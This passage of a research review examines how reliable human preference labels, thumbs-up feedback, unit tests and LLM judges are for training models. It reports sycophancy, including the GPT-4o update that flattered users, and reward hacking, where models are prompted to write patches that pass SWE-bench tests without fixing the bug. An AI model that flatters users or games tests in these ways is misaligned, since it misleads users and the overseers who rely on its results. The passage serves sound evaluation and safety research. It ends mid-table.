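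| Type of response | What lies behind it | Scores that one rater gave the same answer | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever comes to mind | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
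| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task, such as careless reading | 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater's own values or tastes, perhaps not fully formed | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling these types apart by asking the same question again later, rewording it, changing the order of the answers, and comparing a rater's answers to different questions about the same value. Few preference datasets allow these checks, because the same person rarely rates the same thing twice. PRISM contains 683 pairs of ratings in which one person scored near-identical prompts and answers. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs, or 20%. For the median rater, that share was 56%, so the raters who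 contributed many pairs must have been more consistent than the others.

In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical, but the scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of these cases as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artifacts and 2% as genuine preferences. These percentages apply only to ratings already found to be inconsistent, so they don't show that most preference data are non-attitudes.

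The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. The same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. In four other pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be clearly more harmful, but raters scored the other prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of 392 cases.

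These errors do not appear to be random, so a larger sample would not cancel them out. Raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the rest, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's abstract describes the 13.2 points as the effect of removing inconsistent raters, but its results section describes them as the difference between the two groups. If the groups are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

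It's not clear that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who gives nearly every prompt a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the pattern. People can also be consistently too strict. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. They also concede that many comparisons probably reflect stable preferences, particularly when one answer is clearly better than the other, and that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. They are most concerned about questions of values, where the right answer is contested.

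In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used a technique from psychology to test how firmly raters hold their choices. Fifty people picked the better of two AI answers and then explained why. In four trials each, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant rejected an answer that calls Lucifer a planet, then praised it as "specific and accurate" after the swap.

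This evidence is weaker than it looks because the page showed only one answer, without its original label. The test therefore depends on memory as well as preference, and someone can have a good reason for a choice and then forget which answer it was. In a simpler and more worrying result from the same study, participants agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

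Unreliable labels are also hard to detect afterwards. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels at random, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Which labels are wrong matters more than how many. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing them on the 30% with the widest margins left it largely intact. Raters are probably also least sure about the pairs with narrow margins.

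### Tired or distressed raters

A rater's judgement may also depend on the conditions of the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label answers under prolonged stress may come to reward different things, such as immediate emotional validation. They give each answer a score that depends on the rater's state s:

P(A over B in state s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A|s) − r(B|s)))

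The recorded preference is the probability that raters choose one answer over another, averaged over all the states in which they worked. Suppose raters choose a warm answer over a more useful one 40% of the time when rested and 70% of the time when under strain. If 40% of the labels come from raters under strain, the warm answer wins 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 70% = 52% of comparisons. Collecting more labels under the same conditions will not correct this. If many raters work the same shifts, agreement between them will not reveal the problem either.

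Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, not from people who compare chatbot answers, although the same workers may do both. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured whether strain affects preference ratings, but they propose an audit that looks for traces of it in public models' answers, such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much validation comes before any advice. Finding those traces wouldn't show that strain caused them, because rested raters may like warm answers too. A more direct test would need to connect labels to raters' workloads, breaks and previous tasks, but datasets rarely include that information.

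### Different readings of "helpful"

Raters can also disagree because they understand "helpful" differently, even if they want the same things. Ghafouri and colleagues base this point on survey research and do not measure how often this disagreement occurs in preference data. Developers should rewrite an instruction that raters read differently, but a clearer instruction won't make raters agree if they want different things.

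People apply different standards when they rate answers, but the reasons are harder to establish. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates from about 128,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 that an answer with a table beats an otherwise identical one 54% of the time for a user with average tastes, yet 42% of users prefer the answer without it. It also estimates that about 46% dislike emoji and 9% prefer shorter answers. Arena doesn't define a good answer for its users, so they probably differ more in taste than in how they interpret a given standard. The estimates treat every vote as independent, so some of the variation may also come from the same person wanting different things on different days.

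*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) follows individuals across the several conversations that PRISM records for each person. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, so at least some of these differences between people are stable. But adding personal information improved predictions of which answer someone would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points.

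Chen and colleagues also compared what participants said they wanted with what they favoured. Participants who gave factuality a high priority did not reliably favour answers containing more numbers and names, a rough measure of how many facts an answer includes. The same was true on average across seven attributes. Participants did, however, favour models that others had perceived as strong on the attributes they themselves prioritised. Raters who say they want factual answers may therefore mean answers that seem factual.

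### Answers that raters cannot check

A rater who doesn't know the subject has to judge correctness from other clues. Hosking and colleagues found that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that participants thought longer answers were more factual and informative, while the density of numbers and names made almost no difference.

Arena votes give some idea of how much an answer's accuracy affects users' choices. Fradkin and colleagues had a language model score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, then estimated how often the average user would choose one of two answers that differed in only one respect.

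| How the answer differs from an otherwise equal one | Share of comparisons it wins |
|---|---|
| Accuracy score of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Accuracy score of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| Contains a table | 54% |
| Contains emoji | 52% |
| Hedges tentatively | 48% |

Users usually reject badly wrong answers but are much less sensitive to the difference between a fairly accurate answer and a perfect one. By these estimates, an answer that scores 7 for accuracy would narrowly beat one that scores 10 if it were one standard deviation longer (roughly three times as long, given the spread of lengths in the data). Accuracy matters even less for prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win.

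The votes cannot show whether users missed the mistakes or noticed them and didn't mind. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users put no weight on accuracy, but people who cannot recognise errors would look the same in the data. The accuracy scores are also a proxy, since they come from a language model. A second model agreed with the first on whether an answer's accuracy was low, middling or high about 81% of the time, and the two often disagreed about middling scores. Errors in these scores probably make accuracy look less important to users than it is. Wen and colleagues found that raters can also make more mistakes once a model has trained on their approval.

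### Length, formatting, confidence and agreement

Researchers have known for several years that length affects preference data. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models trained to imitate human choices favour longer answers. More recent measurements show the same preference in people, but its size varies. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for which model had written them. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher out of 100, the largest effect of any feature they measured. Scores were 3.7 points higher for relevance to the prompt, 1.9 higher for lists and headings, and 2.1 lower for refusals and disclaimers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones on average.

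The effect of formatting is hard to separate from that of length because longer answers tend to contain more formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French comparison site, found that much of the apparent benefit of formatting disappeared after adjusting for length, although answers with bold text still won more often. It also points out that a longer answer may be more complete, so a preference for length isn't necessarily a bias.

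Yang and colleagues tested how much lawyers' preferences between legal documents depended on length. The better documents in their study were usually longer, so they regenerated the worse document in some pairs to reverse which one was longer, and lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs. About 66% of the lawyers' original preference for the better documents was associated with length. This estimate assumes that being longer helps a good document as much as being shorter hurts it. Part of the effect may be legitimate, because careful legal work often has to cover more exceptions. But if the lawyers had judged quality independently of length, reversing the lengths would have made little difference.

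A reward model can learn a preference for longer answers without learning when extra length is useful. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that a model trained against one such reward model wrote answers much longer than any in the reward model's training data. Some developers subtract a length penalty from the reward, but this can also lower the scores of answers that need to be long.

The evidence on confidence is less clear. Hosking and colleagues showed that an assertive tone affects how factual an answer seems, but that doesn't necessarily make people prefer the answer. In the Arena data, tentative and assertive answers both did slightly worse than otherwise equal ones. Users' preferences varied a lot on both, so raters may not have a general preference for confidence once accuracy and style are held fixed.

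People seem to like answers that agree with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed existing preference data for an earlier paper on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or defer to their views, and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's opinions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the same language model four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy above agreement, two told it to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one left it as it was. After they challenged its answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was correct 82% of the time, the unmodified version 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%.

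Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. Average satisfaction was 3.8 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.4 for the unmodified version. Participants also rated the accuracy-first version the least respectful of the four. The policy questions had no correct answer and nobody rated the factual ones, so these results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed, so participants may have disliked its manner.

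People want agreement only up to a point. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the unmodified one, which already agreed with users most of the time. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as answers went from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, then fell when the validation became excessive. Participants found a very sycophantic AI biased and too eager to please. A reward model trained only on mild examples might not learn this limit.

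### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

Developers also collect feedback from ordinary users, usually as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Unlike a paid rater, who compares two answers, the user sees only one, normally has a personal stake in it, and decides whether to leave feedback at all. A thumbs-down often means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up can mean the answer was correct, kind or entertaining. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, found a similar ambiguity in votes on 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Popular answers tended to be emotional and memorable, and explicit reasoning had a weak negative association with votes. They therefore treat votes as a sign of engagement, not a direct measure of preference.

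In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, because it had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company normally trains its models on a combination of reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

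OpenAI's standard evaluations before release found no serious problem, and the small number of users who received the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

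The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and said that it would test for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for delaying a release.

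OpenAI's account does not show how much the thumbs signal contributed, because the company changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It does show a weakness in the A/B tests, which relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and so shared any bias in the new training signal. Similarly, risk tools that all rely on arrests can agree with one another and still be wrong. The expert testers' impressions were vague but depended less on the thumbs ratings.

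### Approval now and benefit later

Users give most ratings within moments of reading an answer, before they can act on it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examined advice about personal conflicts. Participants trusted a sycophantic model more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again. Compared with people who received non-sycophantic advice, they were also 28% less willing to repair the conflict in a study with hypothetical chats and 10% less willing in one with live chats. One possible reason is that the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often. Participants only stated their intentions, so the researchers don't know whether the relationships suffered.

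In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined over 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated. They used a classifier to find conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead to actions that don't reflect the user's values. For example, some people had Claude write every message in a romantic relationship and apparently sent the messages unchanged. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that severe cases occur in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations.

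The news site The Decoder reports that approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's judgements or sent its messages. Some wrote things like "you made me do stupid things". This fits the idea that people can like advice at first and regret it later, but the report compares different conversations rather than the same people over time. If the classifier used expressions of regret to identify these cases, some of the fall would also result from how the cases were selected. Approval did not fall below average among users who had adopted false beliefs. Later ratings may not help here, because people who still hold a false belief have no reason to regret the conversation that led to it.

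Immediate approval doesn't always come at the expense of later benefit. In another study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people revised two emails using feedback from one of the same four versions of the model. A language model scored the quality of the final emails, and the scores did not differ significantly between versions. The emails were simple, so better feedback may not have been able to improve them much. Researchers have mostly measured approval and benefit over a single session, and longer studies could give different results.

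### When preference is the target

For some tasks, there is nothing better to measure than what people like, although some of these criticisms assume otherwise. Lambert's examples are which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. If a user asks for a poem about a goldfish and prefers one version, no hidden fact can make that choice wrong. The same applies to jokes, the style of a story and whether a correct answer should come as a table or a paragraph.

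A paid rater's preference is only a proxy for the user's. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a system that picks the best of ten models' answers to each prompt. When the picks were based on the average user's tastes, they beat the best single model's answers 54% of the time. This rose to 65% when the picks were based on each user's own tastes. These figures are predicted from past votes and weren't tested with real users, but they suggest that averaging over raters loses a good deal of information when the goal is to measure taste.

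In many tasks, the quality of a response depends only partly on the user's taste. A user is the best judge of whether an explanation of a drug's side effects is clear, but not of whether it is correct. Someone asking for advice about a quarrel can say which answer feels supportive now, but the rating may be meant to measure what they would think of the advice a month later. For code, mathematics and factual questions, preference can help choose between correct answers but cannot establish which ones are correct.

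Preferences can also be useful when a correct standard exists but is hard to write down. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study identified the better of two documents more often by comparing them directly (66.9%) than by scoring each against a list of criteria written by other lawyers (54.2%). Experienced lawyers may recognise qualities, such as persuasiveness, that such a list leaves out. However, the list may have been a poor match for the differences the researchers created between documents, and much of the lawyers' success in direct comparisons was correlated with document length.

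## What does a pass from an automated grader record?

Developers usually grade code by running it against unit tests instead of asking a rater whether it looks right. A pass means that the code succeeded on every test, but it is only indirect evidence of how the code handles inputs that the tests leave out. Essays and advice can't be run, so developers grade them with an LLM judge. A pass then means that a language model labeled the criteria as met.

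### How tests grade a patch

Much of the evidence on faulty tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each task comes from a resolved issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a change to the code). The grader then runs tests that the model doesn't see. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others already passed and should still pass. The patch has to pass them all. The project's own fix serves as the reference.

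The programmers wrote most of these tests to check one particular change, not to define every correct solution, so the tests can miss a fault (a false pass) or demand a detail that the issue never mentions (a false fail). A patch can also pass because it fixes the bug, yet be so untidy that the project would refuse it. That pass is correct if developers want to know whether the bug is gone, and wrong if they want to know whether the code is ready to use.

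### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used the wider target in a March 2026 study. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches by AI agents using five models, covering 95 tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests.

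Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. Some rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, faults that the tests missed. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

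Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers are as unpredictable about AI patches as about human ones. METR partly checked this by counting a patch as acceptable if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, so there was less noise to correct for, and the results were very similar.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Test pass rates rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the figure fell to 4.1 with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the gap shrank.

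The study also has limits that affect the 24-point figure. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers normally revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and several generations have followed it. The main improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality, so the gap may well be smaller for current models. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

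### Wrong patches that pass

Maintainers object to style as well as faults. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked only at how the code behaves. For each of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two projects, Rajan gave an attacking model the issue, its tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and asked it to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. A script then compared each passing patch's behaviour with the reference fix's on 6 to 12 inputs.

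| Attacking model | Tasks that accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference | Tasks where the difference shows on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. The tests were the same in every row, so the share of tasks with exploitable tests depends both on the tests and on how hard someone tries to exploit them. A test suite that seemed safe with one model may not be safe with the next. Many of the wrong patches handled the exact cases the tests check but left the general problem unsolved.

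The middle column probably overstates the problem, because a patch can differ from the reference on some obscure input and still be a valid fix. The last row is closest to training, where a model normally can't see the reference. About 31% of the passing patches in those runs were the reference fix itself, even though the attacker was supposed to write a wrong one, so the comparison with the reference is necessary. The attacker may have memorised the fix, or the fix may have been the shortest patch that passes.

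An attack measures what the tests permit, not what models do when nobody asks them to cheat. Rajan compared 134 public submissions to the benchmark and found that pass rates were 28.6 points higher on the 28 tasks Sonnet 5.5 had exploited in its first run than on other tasks of the same difficulty. But most of this difference arises because the attacker could exploit only tasks it was able to pass, and those are easier for all models. A smaller difference remained when Rajan combined three runs and adjusted for this.

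Training data gives more direct evidence. The coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B was fine-tuned on 5,016 agent runs, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that were not identical to the reference. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4% did so on a case that the issue describes. A language model then reviewed this last group and judged 60 patches, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong. It considered most of the others harmless, for example because they only changed the order of the output. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did, so the gold label was arguably at fault.

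The 6.9% figure depends on the reviewer. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked 32 others as wrong, which gives 6.4% if both have to agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person checked the verdicts. In another training set, R2E-Gym, the rate was 5.4%, and in a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces it was 2.3% under a stricter review. These rates are much lower than the 57.8% of tasks that a determined attacker could exploit, but they mean developers fine-tuned models on some wrong fixes that the tests had labelled as correct.

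Estimates vary even more for DeepSWE, a newer benchmark. Rajan confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models as wrong, or 0.9%. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of the passing runs it examined. Rajan counts a patch as wrong only if it behaves differently on a stated requirement and three model reviews agree. Rajan calls the result a lower bound. TestJack writes new tests for requirements that a patch might violate and counts the patch as wrong if it fails a test that the reference passes. The two audits also covered different models and runs. Without a common standard for a wrong patch, neither number can serve as the false pass rate.

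Graders for scientific work did better. An agent with an hour per task failed to exploit any of 61 graders in Terminal-Bench-Science, which check outputs such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. Rajan also corrupted the reference outputs by scaling them or adding noise, and 5 of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong values. The agent had attempted the tasks for four of those five graders without finding the weakness, so a failed attack does not prove that a grader is sound.

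### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI found that the tests in SWE-bench Verified can also reject correct solutions. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They concluded that faults in the tests or the description made 59.4% of these tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function by a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

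OpenAI chose these tasks because models often failed them, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower. If no other task had such a fault, the flawed ones would make up about 16% of the 500. METR's maintainers found few false fails when they reviewed patches that had failed the tests, and would have accepted a patch for only one of 27 issues. The two results are compatible because OpenAI's reviewers checked whether the tests could reject a correct patch, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches, most of which may have been bad anyway.

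A pass on a strict test can also be evidence of something unrelated to programming skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the release that added it. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. A pass on such a task may record that the model saw the project's later code during training.

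OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken too. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a review by engineers found 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Epoch AI, the source of METR's agent runs, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

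### Repairing the tests

Developers increasingly ask language models to write more tests to prevent false passes, but these tests can be wrong too. Rajan tried this approach on tasks flagged for repair, then ran each new test on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one asserted the reverse of what the function's documentation describes. Adding such tests would block correct patches along with the wrong one.

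An LLM judge did not reliably catch these problems when asked whether each new test would block the wrong patch and still allow the reference. Running the tests gave a conclusive result for 61 of the judge's 92 positive verdicts, and 30 of those 61 were wrong. The test failed on the reference in 14 cases and passed on both patches in the other 16. In one run, the judge's verdicts implied that seven of eight exploitable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Eight tasks are too few to give a precise success rate, but the disagreement is large enough to take seriously.

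The judge was unnecessary here, because anyone can run a test on both patches. Rajan later kept a new test only if the reference patch passed it and the wrong patch failed it. This yielded working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM data. Each test blocks one known wrong patch, but a different wrong patch for the same task may still pass.

### Rubrics and what they leave out

Execution can't settle whether a medical answer is helpful or a legal argument is persuasive. For work like this, developers often give an LLM judge a rubric. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe the usual calculation. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the criteria have weights:

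score = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

Suppose a rubric for a question about a medicine gives 5 points for naming the main side effects, 3 for warning about alcohol and 2 for plain language, and takes away 4 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that names the side effects in plain language scores 7/10. If the answer also cites a study that doesn't exist, even a perfect judge would still give it 7/10, because the rubric has no criterion for false citations.

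In a study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers identified the better of two documents more often by comparing them than by scoring them with rubrics. Legal experts had written a separate rubric for each of the 30 tasks, and other experts had reviewed the rubrics. To find out why the rubrics still did so badly, the researchers compared the scores that documents of different quality received on single criteria, and about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Scoring also took a median of 4.7 minutes, more than twice as long as comparing.

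The researchers pooled the judgements for each task, ranked the three quality levels by each method, and calculated the correlation with the intended order, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlation averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. This gap looks much larger than the gap in success rates for single judgements because pooling cancels random error. A method that is right two-thirds of the time will usually put three items in the correct order after enough repetitions, while one that is barely better than chance needs many more. With only three items to rank, a single swap also changes the correlation a lot.

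This result may still be partly due to document length and to a poor match between the rubrics and the differences the researchers created. A rubric also has an advantage over a bare preference, because anyone can see which criteria an answer failed.

More detailed rubrics do not necessarily make automated grading more accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of using a language model to score open-ended work, including school essays and biology answers, against expert scores. In the simplest method, which did best, the model reads the whole rubric and gives one score. Its average error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of the baseline graders, which were small or specialised models. Splitting the rubric into weighted subcriteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. The models used as graders, such as GPT-4.1 and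 Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

### Biases and disagreement between judges

Dev and colleagues list several documented biases in LLM judges, including self-preference, where a judge favours its own outputs, and biases towards longer answers and answers in a particular position in the prompt. A developer can detect position bias by swapping two answers and asking the judge again. Length bias is harder to detect, as it is with human raters, and using several judges doesn't help if they all favour long answers.

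A judge can assess each criterion in a separate call or save money by assessing them all at once. Zhang and colleagues found that a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, marked more criteria as met when it assessed them all at once, especially those in the early and middle parts of the list, so a criterion's position affected the score. The effect was much smaller in a larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B.

Different judges can also give quite different results with the same instructions. When Yang and colleagues gave the lawyers' tasks to GPT-5.4, its rubric scores and the lawyers' ordered the quality levels with a correlation of only 0.20. For direct comparisons the correlation was 0.38, while a smaller version of the same model reached 0.61. Some of the trouble with GPT-5.4's rubric scores came from penalties, which cancelled the extra points that better documents earned for meeting criteria. Removing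 the penalties made GPT-5.4's ranking much better and hardly changed the lawyers', although both had used the same rubrics.

### Rubrics learned from a reward model

A reward model gives scores without explanations, so developers often don't know what it has learned from raters. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to extract a rubric from a reward model instead of asking experts to write one. Their method, ARGO, presented in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, looks for a written rubric that produces the same preferences as the model.

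A language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics. An LLM judge uses each one to compare pairs of answers, and a program measures how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. If the reward model gives answer A an 80% chance of being preferred and the judge gives it 55%, the 25-point gap lowers the rubric's score. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write the kinds of rubric that match better, and the model receives information about what worked in earlier attempts before it writes the next batch.

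The researchers applied ARGO to reward models for two groups, one similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for ordinary users put usable content such as code and lists ahead of accuracy, describing such content as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured accepting the user's premise and sounding confident. The rubric for the experts penalised invented details and favoured short, direct answers. The groups saw different prompts and answers, so the contrast doesn't reflect taste alone. A third reward model, trained on people's judgements of web page designs, preferred a page with an attractive layout even though its buttons didn't work.

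ARGO's goal is agreement with the reward model, so a successful rubric inherits the reward model's errors. On a common scale, such as win rates,

rubric − target = (rubric − reward model) + (reward model − target)

ARGO reduces the difference in the first bracket but not the one in the second, which is the reward model's own proxy gap. If the reward model gives confident guesses high scores, a rubric that rewards them counts as a success. A developer who trained on this rubric because it looked clear and reasonable would still be training on the same flawed preferences.

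The benefit of a rubric is that a developer can see that it ranks accuracy below usable content and object, which is hard to do with a number. But Sodhi and colleagues have not tested whether editing the rubric and training on the new version improves the policy. They also report that rubrics trained on the reward model's preferences reached about 76% accuracy on new data, compared with 64% for rubrics trained on users' raw choices. Elsewhere in their work, accuracy means agreement with the reward model. If it does here too, the higher figure doesn't show that those rubrics are closer to what users want.

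### Is a more accurate judge a better trainer?

Developers usually choose a judge by checking how well it agrees with gold labels on a fixed set of answers, but training with the judge that agrees most may not produce the best policy.

An automated grader's scores can agree with reference scores overall without reliably identifying the best answer to each prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Arena prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts produce poor answers from every model, and a judge that gives all of those answers low scores will look accurate even if it can't tell which one is best. When Landesberg used the judge to pick one of the four answers, the improvement over a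 random pick was only 21% of what a perfect judge would have achieved.

Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and two answers to the same prompt received the same score about two-thirds of the time. Asking it to compare answers directly recovered much of the lost information. On a set of 7,000 pairs, the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%, although the set included some very easy pairs.

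Landesberg trained no models, but the finding matters for training methods that subtract a group's average reward, because those methods use only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) considers rewards that combine a judge's score with a test of whether the output works. It proves that if the judge gives every output in a group the same score, the reward ranks the outputs exactly as the test alone would.

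Zhang and colleagues trained two small models on medical and scientific questions, using judges that gave either a yes or no for each criterion or a rating from 0 to 10. Training on the ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, it did so in 7 of 8, even though that judge's ratings were less accurate than its yes-or-no verdicts in all four settings they checked. The ratings produced fewer ties, so more groups of answers gave the model something to learn from.

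Most of these differences were small. On one medical test, for example, the policy scored 0.164 with ratings and 0.158 without, and the second figure varied by 0.014 between runs. Elsewhere in the study, judges that assessed each criterion separately were usually both more accurate and better for training than judges that assessed them all at once. A larger language model used a rubric to score the finished policies, so any bias it shares with the training judges would count as an improvement.

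*Grad2Reward* (2026) also found that a more capable judge may add little. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did almost as well when it judged its own answers during training as when much larger models judged them. The paper uses an unusual method for turning judgements into rewards, so the result may not apply to ordinary rubric scores.

The clearest evidence comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. They then trained policies with each small judge and had the gold judge score the results. Agreement is measured on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

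| Small judge used for training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policy |
|---|---|---|
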